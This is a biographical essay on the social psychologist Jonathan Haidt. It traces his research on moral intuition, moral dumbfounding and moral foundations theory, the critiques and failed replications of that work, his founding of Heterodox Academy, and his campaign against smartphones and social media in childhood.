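# Jonathan Haidt: a professional biography, from moral psychology to the youth mental health campaign

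## Education and the University of Virginia: interviews and experiments on moral judgment, 1985 to 2006

Jonathan Haidt (born 1963) is an American social psychologist at New York University's Stern School of Business. He became known for arguing that people judge right and wrong mostly by intuition and reason afterwards. He later worked on moral foundations theory, an account of why political opponents moralise different things. Since *The Anxious Generation* (2024), many more people have known him as a campaigner against smartphones and social media in childhood.

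Haidt earned a BA in philosophy from Yale in 1985 and a PhD in psychology from the University of Pennsylvania in 1992, where he studied under Jonathan Baron and Alan Fiske. From July 1992 to June 1994 he was a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Chicago under the cultural psychologist Richard Shweder, and a fellowship paid for three months of research in India. After another postdoctoral year with Judith Rodin, he joined the University of Virginia as an assistant professor in August 1995. He became an associate professor in 2001 and a full professor in 2009. These dates come from his May 2026 curriculum vitae (Haidt, 2026).

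Haidt arrived at Stern in New York in July 2011 as a visiting professor of business ethics, and he took up his present chair, the Thomas Cooley Professorship of Ethical Leadership, in June 2012. Many accounts date the chair to 2011, probably because they count the visiting year as part of the permanent post.

### The view he argued against

When Haidt began his doctoral research in 1989, moral psychologists mostly studied reasoning, following the example of Lawrence Kohlberg. Kohlberg gave people dilemmas and recorded how they argued. In the best known, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that may save his dying wife. Kohlberg sorted the answers into six levels of increasing sophistication, and he thought children move up these levels as they learn to see a situation from other people's points of view. In his account, feelings could influence the process, but people reached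 their decisions by reasoning.

Elliot Turiel also emphasized reasoning but asked different questions. He told children about someone breaking a rule, then asked whether the act would still be wrong in a place without that rule. Even young children said that hitting someone is wrong everywhere, but that wearing ordinary clothes to school is wrong only if the school requires a uniform. Turiel concluded that people in every culture identify moral matters by looking for harm, injustice or a violation of rights.

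Shweder disagreed, because he and his colleagues had found that people in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar treated rules about food, clothing and sex roles as universal moral obligations. Turiel and his colleagues had a good counterargument, that Indians and Americans might share a single morality of harm and differ only about the facts. For example, the Indian interviewees thought it was wrong for a widow to eat fish, while Americans saw this rule as an arbitrary custom. But people in Bhubaneswar believed that fish stirs a woman's sexual appetite, and that the widow would act on it and offend her dead husband's spirit, so in their view eating fish would hurt someone.

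### Harmless offences in three cities

Haidt designed his dissertation to get round this answer. He needed examples of acts that offend people but hurt nobody, and he had to ask each person directly whether anyone was hurt. He published the work in 1993 with Silvia Helena Koller and Maria G. Dias as *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* Koller worked at a university in Porto Alegre, in the wealthy south of Brazil, and Dias at one in Recife, in the poor north-east.

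They interviewed 360 people in twelve groups of 30. Each of the three cities (Philadelphia was the third) supplied richer and poorer adults, aged 19 to 26, and richer and poorer children, aged 10 to 12. The richer adults were all university students. The researchers recruited the poorer adults where they could: outside a McDonald's in West Philadelphia, in a night-school class in Recife, and among the maids and gardeners of students' families in Porto Alegre. In Philadelphia, every richer interviewee was white and every poorer one was black, so class differences there could also reflect race. Everyone interviewed in Porto Alegre was white, which gives some check on that problem.

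In one story, a woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans the bathroom with the rags. In another, a son breaks his promise to his dying mother that he would visit her grave. In a third, a brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. In a story that only the adults heard, a man has sex with a dead chicken, then cooks and eats it.

The story in the paper's title shows how the interview worked. A car kills a family's dog in front of their house. The family has heard that dog meat is delicious, so they cook the dog and eat it for dinner. The interviewer asked whether this was very wrong, a little wrong or perfectly OK, and why; whether anyone was hurt; and whether it would bother the person to see it. The two most important questions were whether someone should stop or punish the family and whether, if people in one foreign country often did this and people in another never did, both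 customs were all right or one was bad. Someone who wants the family punished and calls the custom bad wherever it occurs is treating the dinner as a moral offence rather than a matter of taste.

Of the adults, 23% thought the family might harm itself, mostly by falling ill, and 10% named some other victim. But 72% said the sight would bother them. They answered the two main questions as follows.

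| Adults | Stop or punish the family | Wrong in any country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recife, poorer | 57% | 60% |
| Recife, students | 40% | 13% |
| Porto Alegre, poorer | 50% | 60% |
| Porto Alegre, students | 33% | 17% |
| Philadelphia, poorer | 80% | 57% |
| Philadelphia, students | 10% | 7% |

Class accounted for most of the variation. On all five stories, students at the University of Pennsylvania resembled Brazilian students much more than they resembled the poorer adults living around their own campus. The difference between countries was weaker than the researchers had predicted. Among adults it was significant only on the question about foreign customs, and only after the researchers excluded every answer in which the person saw harm or took no offence. The difference was much clearer among children. In Recife, 93% of the poorer children's answers and 82% of the richer children's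 condemned the acts as universally wrong, against 72% and 25% in Philadelphia. In *Moral Psychology*, a page of notes on his own papers, Haidt wrote that he had not expected class to matter more than nationality.

The study meets Turiel's objection fairly well, because the class difference remained when Haidt and colleagues dropped answers that mentioned a victim. They also tested which of two questions better predicted who would judge an act wrong everywhere. In the seven groups that mostly moralised the stories, answers to "would it bother you?" matched the verdict 70% of the time, and answers to "is anyone hurt?" matched it 56% of the time. In the four permissive groups, the harm question was the better predictor, at 66% to 55%. These results fit the idea that feeling drives judgment in some communities, but they can't establish it, because all the answers came from the same half-hour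 interview and any of them could have influenced the others.

The story about siblings kissing was the only one in which a majority of adults expected some harm. 36% worried about the pair and another 23% about someone else, usually the parents. This result matters more in hindsight because Haidt's next and most famous example was also a story about siblings.

### Moral dumbfounding

Some interviewees in the 1993 study were sure of their verdict but struggled to give a reason for it. One child who condemned the woman with the flag hesitantly suggested that the rags might clog the drain. At Virginia, Haidt set out to induce this state with Fredrik Björklund and a student, Scott Murphy. They called it moral dumbfounding, which means holding to a moral judgment while admitting that one can give no reason for it.

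The study was small, and no peer-reviewed journal ever published it. Björklund, Haidt and Murphy released it in 2000 as a 29-page Lund University report, *Moral dumbfounding*. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) reports a sample of 31 Virginia undergraduates, while *“It’s wrong but I can’t explain why!” Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (McHugh, 2018) reports a final sample of 30.

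*Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of university lecture slides from 2025–26, reproduces much of the procedure. Each student faced five tasks. Kohlberg's Heinz dilemma served as the comparison. Two other tasks were stories about shocking but harmless acts, one of incest and one of cannibalism. The last two had nothing to do with morality. In one, the student could drink juice after the experimenter had dipped a sterilised cockroach in it. In the other, the student could accept two dollars for signing a paper that sold his or her soul, with a printed note that the contract was not binding. The experimenter argued against whatever answer the student gave.

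In the incest story, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday from college, decide to make love once in a cabin by the sea. She is on the pill and he uses a condom. They enjoy it, agree not to repeat it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately said this was wrong, then looked for a reason. When they mentioned inbreeding or predicted emotional damage, the interviewer reminded them that the siblings had used contraception and that no emotional damage had occurred. Many ended with something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." The share who said the act was OK rose from 20% at the start to 32% by the end, so about two thirds still condemned it after the interviewer had rejected their arguments.

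The comparison with the Heinz dilemma is the most valuable part of the design, though summaries often leave it out. The same interviewer challenged the students just as much about the stolen drug, but they declared something "just wrong" without giving a reason far less often, and they seldom said they were lost for words. The pressure of the interview therefore did not leave them speechless on every topic.

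### The social intuitionist model

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), Haidt turned these observations into a general theory. The article became his most cited publication. He opens it with Julie and Mark and asks what kind of mind can know that something is wrong without knowing why.

His answer rests on the idea of a moral intuition, a quick, automatic sense that something is good or bad, which a person has without any awareness of weighing evidence or drawing a conclusion. Reasoning, by contrast, is slow and takes effort, and the person can observe at least some of its steps. Haidt insisted that this is not the old opposition of emotion and thought, since he counted intuition as a form of thinking too. Six links, or processes, connect intuition, judgment and reasoning, within one person and between people:

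1. Intuitive judgment. Something happens, an intuition responds, and the judgment appears in the mind without effort.
2. Post hoc reasoning. Having judged, the person looks for arguments that support the judgment.
3. Reasoned persuasion. The person puts those arguments to someone else. Haidt thought they seldom work, and that when they do it is because they set off a new intuition in the listener.
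4. Social persuasion. The bare fact that friends or allies have taken a view pulls a person towards it, with no argument at all.
5. Reasoned judgment. Someone reasons to a conclusion that overrides the first intuition. Haidt expected this to be rare and to need a weak intuition and a mind with capacity to spare. The intuition usually survives underneath.
6. Private reflection. While thinking a case over, often by imagining someone else's position, a person has a second intuition that conflicts with the first. The stronger one may win, or the person may settle it by applying a rule.

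If a woman tells a friend that Robert has treated her badly, the friend will normally take her side without thinking about Robert's reasons (link 4). If the friend is also friends with Robert, he may defend him. The two will then argue, each going through links 1 to 3 in turn and trying to make the other see Robert differently.

In this model, a person's reasoning does cause moral judgments, but mostly other people's. Kohlberg and Turiel had concentrated on links 5 and 6, while Haidt emphasized the first four. He thought most people reason about morality like a lawyer building a case rather than a judge looking for the truth. He meant this as a description, not as advice, and cited work by Baron, his old adviser, showing that intuitions can lead to disastrous public policy.

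Haidt presented the model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact. That seems right, because most of the studies he drew on concerned attitudes, first impressions and persuasion, and he was arguing that moral judgment works the same way. He had a stronger case that his opponents' data fitted either theory. Turiel and colleagues had found that people who think life begins at conception tend to oppose abortion, and they interpreted the belief as the source of the judgment. Haidt pointed out that a gut feeling against abortion could just as well produce the belief.

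### Whether people have reasons after all

Pizarro and Bloom (2003) raised an early objection in *The intelligence of the moral intuitions*. They accepted that many moral judgments are fast, but argued that earlier thinking shapes the intuitions behind them. Someone who has reasoned her way to vegetarianism, for example, may later feel instant disgust at a steak. They added that people often deliberate at length about real dilemmas in their own lives. In a short reply that year, *The emotional dog does learn new tricks*, Haidt granted, as its title suggests, that people can retrain their intuitions. Links 5 and 6 had already left room for private reasoning, so the disagreement was about how often it happens. Dumbfounding interviews cannot settle that, because they sample only a few bizarre cases.

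Royzman and colleagues challenged the interviews themselves, suspecting that people never believed the story. When 24 students rated its claims from 0 (not believable) to 100, they gave an average of 83 to the siblings keeping their secret, but only 25 to the relationship not suffering and 20 to nobody facing bad consequences.

In a second study they interviewed 28 students much as Haidt had done. Of these, 21 condemned the act, and none changed their minds when challenged. Fifteen endorsed a statement that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong, which looked like dumbfounding. Yet all 21 also said they could not believe that the siblings' act would have no bad consequences. When the experimenters pointed out the mismatch, most explained that they had felt under pressure or had assumed they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible. Haidt had complained that Kohlberg's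 interviews pushed people to reason more than they would on their own, and now his critics were saying that his own interviews led people to abandon reasons they had.

A third study, with 53 students, counted only those who believed that the story involved no harm and that harmless acts are never wrong. Fourteen met both conditions, and four of them had still condemned the siblings. In follow-up interviews, one of the four withdrew her verdict, one gave up the principle, and one said he had only been reporting what society thinks, which left one of the 53 students dumbfounded.

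This seriously weakens the sibling story as evidence, but the figure of one in 53 depends on a very strict filter that removes everyone who expects harm. Royzman and colleagues allow that people may expect harm because they have already sensed a wrong, as Link 2 of Haidt's model predicts. Royzman and colleagues also ran no comparison with the Heinz dilemma, as noted in the slides of *Moral Dumbfounding*.

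Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019) offered a simpler explanation in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*. They observed that people condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely, because of what could have happened. Julie and Mark also took a risk, even if it turned out well. Using a version in which the two are cousins, the researchers found a correlation of 0.64 between how likely people thought harm had been and how wrong they judged the act. In a later experiment with 636 people, those who first read about three ways the act could have gone badly judged it more harshly than those who read about neutral alternatives, at 5.04 against 4.57 on a seven-point scale.

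The experiment shows that thoughts of risk can affect the verdict, though the shift is small. The correlations support Stanley and colleagues' case less than they seem to, because in five of the six stories tested, disgust correlated more strongly with the verdict than perceived risk did (0.80 against 0.61 for the cousins). Stanley and colleagues argue that dumbfounding gives no grounds for saying that reasons don't matter, and they don't deny that feeling may matter too.

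McHugh, by contrast, produced dumbfounding in three new studies, and found that people do not reliably state the principles supposedly guiding them or apply them from one case to the next. *Reasons or Rationalisations*, a later paper, reports that few participants consistently gave a harm-based reason, endorsed it and applied it elsewhere. If people condemn incest because of its risks, they should also care about comparable risks in other settings, but mostly they don't seem to. But McHugh also tested two explanations of dumbfounding over seven studies, including a conflict between fast intuition and slow reasoning, and found only weak support for either. Dumbfounding is probably real, but less common and less well understood than the 2001 article implied.

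### The disgust experiments

If feelings cause moral judgments, then changing someone's feelings should change their judgments. Neither the 1993 study nor the dumbfounding interviews had tried to change people's feelings, but two sets of experiments did.

Thalia Wheatley and Haidt (2005) hypnotized people who respond strongly to hypnosis and told them to feel a flash of disgust when they read an ordinary word, "take" for some and "often" for others. The participants then read short accounts of misconduct and judged them more severely when the text contained their word. Some even found fault with a student representative who had only chosen discussion topics that would interest professors and students.

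Simone Schnall, Haidt and colleagues (2008) had people make moral judgments near a foul smell, at a filthy desk, after recalling something disgusting or after watching a disgusting film. Their judgments became harsher, mainly among people who pay close attention to their own bodily sensations. Haidt called this the clearest evidence to date that disgust unrelated to the matter being judged makes moral judgment more severe.

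The finding that disgust makes people's moral judgments harsher has not held up well. In a 2015 meta-analysis of 50 published and unpublished studies, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin found a small average effect, about a tenth of a standard deviation, which disappeared when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Schnall, Haidt and their co-authors replied that the analysis had confirmed most of their findings and that Landy and Goodwin had drawn the wrong conclusions from it. They argued in part that an average over all participants hides an effect that depends on bodily awareness. That is a reasonable point about the 2008 paper, but it means giving up any broad claim that disgust makes judgments harsher. In 2020, eleven laboratories with 1,137 participants repeated another team's related experiment, in which a bitter drink had made people judge more harshly.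 They found no effect.

This weakens the social intuitionist model less than one might expect. The model requires judgments to arise quickly and without conscious steps, but it does not require a bad smell in the room to influence them. Still, the disgust experiments had been the most direct causal evidence for the role of feeling. Without them, the case again rests largely on correlations and on analogies with other kinds of judgment.

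### Elevation and *The Happiness Hypothesis*

Haidt's work on disgust also led him to study its opposite. People recoil when they see someone behave in a degraded way, and he asked what they feel when they see an act of unusual goodness. He called this feeling elevation, a warm, open feeling in the chest along with a wish to become a better person. His first article on it appeared in 2000, and in 2001 he won the grand prize of the Templeton Prize in Positive Psychology, a new field that studied what goes well in people's lives. Much of the early evidence consisted of people's descriptions of their own feelings, but a later experiment, which he published with Jennifer Silvers in 2008, looked for a physical response. Nursing mothers watched either an uplifting television clip or a comedy with their babies beside them, and those who saw the uplifting clip were more likely to nurse or leak milk.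 Silvers and Haidt had not measured the hormone oxytocin, but they took this result as a hint that it is involved.

Haidt discusses elevation in his first book for general readers, *The Happiness Hypothesis* (2006), which had an anniversary edition in 2026. In it he compares ten ideas that recur in ancient writings with modern research, and finds some better supported than others. Buddhist and Stoic writers taught that happiness comes from within and that chasing outward things is futile. Haidt thought they went too far, because research shows that some outward conditions, such as close relationships and a short commute, make a lasting difference.

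The book's best-known image restates the 2001 model for general readers. Conscious reasoning is a rider on an elephant, and the elephant is the rest of the mind, including intuitions, emotions and habits. The rider can look ahead and pull on the reins, but he gets his way only when the elephant has no strong wishes. Arguing with the elephant achieves little, so Haidt advised people who wanted to change to retrain it slowly through meditation, cognitive therapy and, for some people, drugs such as Prozac.

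## Questionnaires and campus politics: moral foundations theory and Heterodox Academy, 2004 to 2018

Haidt's 2001 article left open which intuitions people have, and why the same story could strike a student in Philadelphia and a poor adult in Recife so differently. He took up both questions with Craig Joseph, a researcher at the University of Chicago. *Intuitive ethics* (Haidt and Joseph, 2004) proposed that people are born ready to feel flashes of approval or disapproval at a few kinds of social event, and that each culture builds its own virtues on those feelings. They compared this readiness to the way people acquire fears. People easily learn to fear snakes, but it is very hard to make anyone fear flowers.

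To compile their list, Haidt and Joseph compared five works by other scholars. Two were about what all cultures share, two were about how cultures differ, and one, by the primatologist Frans de Waal, was about the building blocks of morality in other primates. They wrote down the situations that each author said people (or chimpanzees) clearly approve or disapprove of, then counted how many of the five works mentioned each one. Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy appeared in all five. Haidt and Joseph added purity based on their own and others' research, because so much religious law deals with food, sex, menstruation and corpses.

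Haidt and Joseph also compared morality to taste. The tongue has only five kinds of receptor, but together with smell they produce a great variety of flavours. Haidt and Joseph suggested that a few "social receptors" might produce a similar variety in morality. Each would have evolved for one purpose but now respond to other things too. For example, mothers who noticed their children's distress raised more surviving children, and the same response now makes people pity baby seals and cartoon characters.

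A count of five works shows that scholars keep noticing the same concerns, but not that the mind has a separate mechanism for each. Haidt and Joseph suggested such mechanisms only as a possibility.

In 2004 they had treated loyalty as one of the virtues of hierarchy. By 2007 they had made it a foundation of its own, which brought the list to five. *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, a study of Dutch translations, defines them roughly as follows:

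- Care: preventing harm to others.
- Fairness: avoiding cheating and unfair treatment, and upholding justice and rights.
- Loyalty: meeting one's obligations to a group, even at a cost to oneself.
- Authority: respecting tradition, the social order and the duties of rank.
- Sanctity, or purity: avoiding physical and spiritual contamination, a concern linked to disgust.

Joseph and Haidt had set out to explain differences between cultures, but Haidt soon applied the theory to American politics. Haidt and Jesse Graham, then his doctoral student at Virginia, argued in *When morality opposes justice* (2007) that conservatives have many moral concerns that liberals do not recognise as moral.

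### Turning answers into scores

To test this idea, they needed to measure how much each foundation matters to a person. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire does this in two halves. In one, people rate how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, such as "whether or not someone's action showed love for his or her country" (loyalty). In the other, they rate how far they agree with statements such as "People should not do things that are disgusting ..." (purity), which condenses Haidt's earlier stories about harmless offences.

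The standard version has 30 questions, six for each foundation, answered on a scale from 0 to 5. A person's score on a foundation is the average of the six answers, so someone who answers the purity questions with 5, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2 has a purity score of 3.5.

In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009) used early versions of both halves of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in their first two studies, with 3,825 volunteers in all. In a third study they asked how much money people would want for breaking a moral rule, such as kicking a dog in the head. In a fourth they counted words in liberal and conservative sermons. In all four studies, they reported that liberals relied mostly on care and fairness, while conservatives drew on all five foundations more evenly.

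The second study had 2,212 American volunteers, including 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives. Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012), in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, later published their average scores:

| Foundation | Relevance: liberals | Relevance: conservatives | Agreement: liberals | Agreement: conservatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Care | 4.00 | 3.43 | 3.53 | 2.98 |
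| Fairness | 3.78 | 3.11 | 3.76 | 3.05 |
| Loyalty | 2.60 | 2.72 | 1.85 | 2.32 |
| Authority | 2.44 | 2.88 | 2.39 | 3.58 |
| Purity | 2.33 | 3.02 | 1.63 | 3.04 |

Liberals and conservatives differed greatly in their agreement with the purity statements, by about 1.3 standard deviations, but hardly at all in how relevant they rated loyalty. Conservatives also rated care the most relevant of the five foundations. The popular summary that conservatives have five foundations and liberals have two therefore overstates the difference between their answers.

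Volunteers of all political views also exaggerated the differences between liberals and conservatives, and liberals were the least accurate. When Graham and his co-authors asked the volunteers to answer as a typical conservative would, they rated the relevance of care at 2.46 on average, a full point below conservatives' own rating.

The sermon result has held up worst. Jeremy Frimer repeated the analysis on a much larger scale in 2020 and found only limited support for the original result, with effects roughly 38 times smaller.

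### What web volunteers can show

Most of this research used online volunteers, many of them from YourMorals.org, which Haidt co-founded. Visitors usually found the site through publicity about psychology or by searching for words related to morality. *Understanding Libertarian Morality* (Iyer, Koleva and colleagues, 2012) reported 157,804 American participants, of whom 61.5% called themselves liberal and 13.5% conservative.

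A sample like this can show that self-described conservatives and liberals answer differently, but not how common any moral outlook is in the country. Graham and his co-authors could at least check their 2012 results against a telephone survey of 1,001 randomly chosen people. A questionnaire also cannot show whether people behave as their answers suggest.

It is also unclear whether moral intuitions draw people towards a political side, as Haidt's theory suggests, or follow from their politics. In 2019 Peter Hatemi and colleagues reported that people's politics predicted their later foundation scores, but their foundation scores did not predict their later politics, as one would expect if people pick up their moral concerns from their party. Part of the argument is about measurement. In a reply to a critical study, posted on the website of The Righteous Mind, Haidt rejected scores based on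 two questions per foundation and said he would not endorse any version with fewer than 20 questions in total.

### Are the foundations real?

The philosophers Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland argued in 2011 that Haidt and Joseph had not produced the evidence from genetics, neuroscience and child development that a claim of innateness needs. Haidt and Joseph replied that by "innate" they meant something weaker than a fixed mechanism. They called a trait innate if the mind starts with a rough draft of it, which experience then revises.

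This makes the claim more believable but also harder to test. Haidt and Joseph had themselves described the rival explanation in 2004, that cultures resemble one another because they all have to raise children, share resources and settle disputes. Haidt co-wrote a 2011 study in which even three-year-olds reacted to unequal rewards, which is some evidence that a sense of fairness is innate, although children may have learned it by that age.

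The psychologist Kurt Gray doubts that there are several moral foundations. He thinks people judge an act wrong when they perceive someone hurting a vulnerable victim, and that offences against purity or loyalty seem wrong because people see harm in them. In experiments published in 2014, Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward found that people under time pressure were more likely to see victims in supposedly harmless acts, which suggests that they don't invent the harm afterwards to justify their judgment. Gray repeated the argument for general readers in *Outraged* (2025).

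Haidt and his colleagues answer that a concept of harm broad enough to include insulting a flag and polluting a soul no longer explains much. They have a point, because even if Gray is right about what happens in the mind, predicting who will see harm in what still requires something like the list of foundations.

A more technical criticism is that the questionnaire may not measure five separate things. If it does, people who score high on one of the six loyalty questions should tend to score high on the others, in every population. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, tested this with 11,496 people and found that the five-part model fitted poorly. Care and fairness held up, but loyalty split into loyalty to family and loyalty to country, and purity split from sanctity. Other researchers have found that the structure differs between black and white Americans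 and between religious and non-religious people.

The choice of examples also matters. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* points out that a question about love of country measures patriotism as well as loyalty, and that liberals might score higher if it asked about love for a labour union. Haidt had come close to making this criticism himself in *Liberals condemn sacrilege too*, a 2015 paper he co-wrote about the desecration of a mountain in Patagonia.

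Haidt has also changed the list of foundations. Libertarians did not fit the original five. When Iyer and his co-authors grouped volunteers by their answers, one group of 354 people scored above 4 on both personal and economic liberty and below 3 on everything else, and about 60% of them called themselves libertarians. In *The Righteous Mind* (2012), Haidt added liberty as a sixth foundation. He also redefined fairness as mainly a matter of proportion, because economic conservatives had told him they understood it as people getting what they had earned.

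In 2023, Mohammad Atari, Haidt and colleagues introduced a new 36-question version of the moral foundations questionnaire, developed with data from 25 populations. It measures equality and proportionality separately and has no scale for liberty. It performed better across cultures than the original, but independent checks are still under way. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026) is a plan to test a German version on about 1,200 people.

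These changes don't contradict Haidt and his colleagues, who conceded in a 2013 chapter, *Moral Foundations Theory*, that their list of foundations was unlikely to survive the next several years unchanged. A theory with a flexible list is hard to refute, so the chapter also proposed criteria for deciding what counts as a foundation.

### *The Righteous Mind*

Haidt presented all this to general readers in *The Righteous Mind*. He begins with the social intuitionist model and the rider on the elephant, then uses the foundations and the comparison with taste to argue that morality covers more than harm and fairness. In the third part he claims that morality "binds and blinds", meaning that it helps people cooperate but makes it hard for them to see any sense in the other side's morality. He says that human beings are mostly selfish but can also lose themselves in a group, somewhat as bees serve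 a hive, and that religion and politics both draw on this ability. Haidt thinks the ability evolved partly through competition between groups, an idea that many evolutionary biologists reject.

In 2016 the philosopher Tamsin Shaw criticised the book, along with others by psychologists, in *The New York Review of Books*. She argued that research on how people reach moral judgments cannot show which judgments are right, and that psychologists have no special authority on that question. Haidt and Steven Pinker published a joint reply. Haidt and his colleagues had already written in the 2013 chapter that their project was descriptive, not normative. That is a fair defence of the questionnaires, but Haidt goes further in the book. He tells liberals that conservatives understand something important about what holds a society together, and a survey of moral concerns cannot show that they do.

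Many readers concluded from the book that they could persuade opponents by appealing to the foundations those opponents care about. Early experiments by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer supported this. But a study published in 2026 found no evidence that reframing political positions this way changed support for them among either liberals or conservatives.

### The missing conservatives

If people reason mainly to defend what they already feel, they need opponents to catch their mistakes, and Haidt thought his own field had almost none. In January 2011, shortly before he moved to New York University, he gave a talk in San Antonio to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. He asked the audience of about a thousand to indicate their politics by raising their hands. *The New York Times* reported that he estimated 80% were liberals and counted three conservatives. He said that social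 psychologists had become a "tribal-moral community" and suggested that the society aim for 10% of its members to be conservative by 2020.

A show of hands is weak evidence, since conservatives in that room had good reason to keep their hands down. In 2015 José Duarte, Haidt and four colleagues made the case more carefully in *Ideological diversity will improve psychological science*. They cited surveys in which Democrats among academic psychologists outnumbered Republicans by more than ten to one, a far wider margin than a few decades earlier. They also argued that the imbalance had distorted some research. One study classed people as denying "environmental realities" if they did not expect an environmental catastrophe soon, although the statement they rejected was a prediction.

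They thought conservatives were scarce partly because few chose the field and partly because of hostility and discrimination. In a 2012 survey, Yoel Inbar and Joris Lammers had asked social psychologists whether they would favour the more liberal of two equally qualified job candidates. Only 18% of the liberals answered "not at all". The question was hypothetical, and the 82% who gave any other answer include many who admitted to only a slight preference. By a stricter count, 43% chose the middle of the scale or higher.

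The journal printed 33 commentaries alongside the article. Duarte, Haidt and their colleagues were surprised to find that nearly all the commentators agreed that the field was politically uniform and that this sometimes harmed its research. The commentators disagreed mostly about the remedy. Some doubted that recruiting more conservatives would improve the science and thought better methods would do more to control bias. The authors replied that political diversity would still help, but conceded in the title of their reply that "it may be harder than we thought".

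### Heterodox Academy

In September 2015 Haidt founded Heterodox Academy with Nicholas Quinn Rosenkranz, a law professor at Georgetown University, and Chris Martin, then a sociology graduate student at Emory University. It began as a website where a small group of academics argued for viewpoint diversity, meaning a mix of political and intellectual opinions in universities and academic fields. It has since grown into an organisation with several thousand members.

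Haidt directed Heterodox Academy until December 2017, chaired its board from January 2018 to August 2025 and remains a board member. He had already co-founded Ethical Systems, a group in his new field that aimed to bring research on ethical behaviour to businesses.

Haidt has come to describe the purpose of Heterodox Academy in more combative terms. The 2015 paper was about errors in research, but on his profile page at the Foundation Against Intolerance and Racism, he writes that he co-founded the academy "to push back against illiberalism in universities". The two concerns overlap but need separate evidence, because a department could be politically one-sided and still treat dissenters well.

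Haidt later resigned from the American Psychological Association (2021) and the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (2022) because he believed they were politicising psychology and abandoning the pursuit of truth. He objected in particular to the second society asking prospective conference speakers to explain how their work would advance its equity and anti-racism goals. In *The Two Fiduciary Duties of Professors*, an essay that Heterodox Academy published in September 2022, he argued that scholars owe their first loyalty to the truth.

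### *The Coddling of the American Mind*

Heterodox Academy was mostly about professors, but Haidt was also writing about students. Greg Lukianoff, the president of a free speech organisation then called the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education, had been treated for depression with cognitive behavioural therapy. This therapy teaches patients to notice distorted thinking habits, such as assuming the worst or treating a feeling as proof. Lukianoff thought universities were teaching students these same habits, for example by warning them about upsetting material in books. He and Haidt made this argument in *The Atlantic* in 2015, and their essay became the fifth most viewed in the magazine's history.

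They expanded it into a book in 2018, organised around three beliefs that they considered false and harmful:

- What doesn't kill you makes you weaker.
- Always trust your feelings.
- Life is a battle between good people and evil people.

Much of the evidence in the book comes from particular incidents. At Berkeley in February 2017, rioters forced the university to cancel a talk by the right-wing provocateur Milo Yiannopoulos. A month later, protesters at Middlebury College stopped the political scientist Charles Murray from speaking to an audience, and a professor with him was injured. Lukianoff and Haidt also offered broader explanations, including political polarisation, more protective parenting, less unsupervised play and the rise in adolescent depression.

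The political scientist Jeffrey Sachs challenged this picture in *The Washington Post* in March 2018. He noted that young Americans were at least as willing as older Americans to let most kinds of offensive speakers talk. Lukianoff's organisation recorded only a few dozen attempts a year to keep speakers off campus, in a country with more than 4,000 colleges. Haidt and Sean Stevens, a researcher at Heterodox Academy, replied that the surveys mostly covered an older generation, and that campuses had changed when people born after about 1995 began to arrive in 2013.

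That reply could be right, but the incidents in the book are not enough to prove it. They show that some campuses had serious trouble, but journalists and campaigners are much more likely to report a riot than an ordinary lecture. To show that a whole generation had changed, Haidt needed data on young people in general, most of whom had never disrupted a talk.

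## The case against phones and social media: trends, correlations and experiments, 2018 to 2026

Jean Twenge, a psychologist who compares generations using large surveys, had the kind of data that *The Coddling of the American Mind* mostly lacked. In 2017, in an *Atlantic* article and the book *iGen*, she linked a sudden fall in teenagers' mental health to smartphones. Haidt later wrote in *Why Some Researchers Think I'm Wrong About Social Media and Mental Illness* that she was the first to raise the alarm in a major way.

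In 2019 Haidt and Twenge put two documents online for other researchers to criticise. One gathered figures on adolescent mood disorders since 2010, and the other studies of social media and mental health, including those that found no harm. Zach Rausch, Haidt's research assistant, works on both. *Responses to comments on*, a post written mainly by Rausch, describes him as handling all the datasets, reviews and graphs. He told Fortune that they had collected hundreds of studies, "a lot of them low-quality, some better quality".

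Haidt meant to spend a sabbatical in 2021 on a long-delayed book about capitalism, but he kept wondering why public life seemed to be going so wrong. He offered *The Atlantic* eight essays on the question, and the editor asked for a single big essay, which came out in April 2022. He then sold Penguin Press a book about social media and democracy, which was to open with one chapter on young people. Documenting the rise in depression, self-harm and suicide alone took a whole chapter, so he split the project in two. The half about children became *The Anxious Generation*. His May 2026 CV does not list the democracy book among his published books.

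He tells this story in the welcome post of After Babel, the newsletter he launched on 1 February 2023 to publish findings early and hear objections before he finished the books. Rausch became its lead researcher, a half-time job that subscriptions help pay for. The first long posts argued that the decline began around 2012, affected liberal girls first and also occurred in other English-speaking countries and in Scandinavia. In the most important one, Haidt wrote that scepticism about social media's role had been reasonable in 2019 but no longer was, and he called social media "a substantial cause, not just a tiny correlate" of depression and anxiety (After Babel, 2023).

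### *The Anxious Generation*

Haidt argues in the book that a play-based childhood gave way to a phone-based one. *Panic First, Evidence Later* (Grimes and Ohakpougwu, 2026), a digest of his critics' arguments, dates the change he describes to roughly 2010–2015. In his account, children had already lost much of their unsupervised play, and smartphones then took up the time they still spent together.

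Haidt names four harms: less time with friends, less sleep, fragmented attention and addiction. He thinks girls suffer more because they spend more time on visual platforms such as Instagram, where they compare their looks with other people's, face bullying and exclusion, and see other girls displaying their mental disorders. He also thinks timing matters because the brain changes quickly during puberty.

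Haidt proposes four norms:

- No smartphones before high school. Parents can give younger children basic phones.
- No social media before 16.
- Phone-free schools, for the whole school day.
- More independence, free play and responsibility in the real world.

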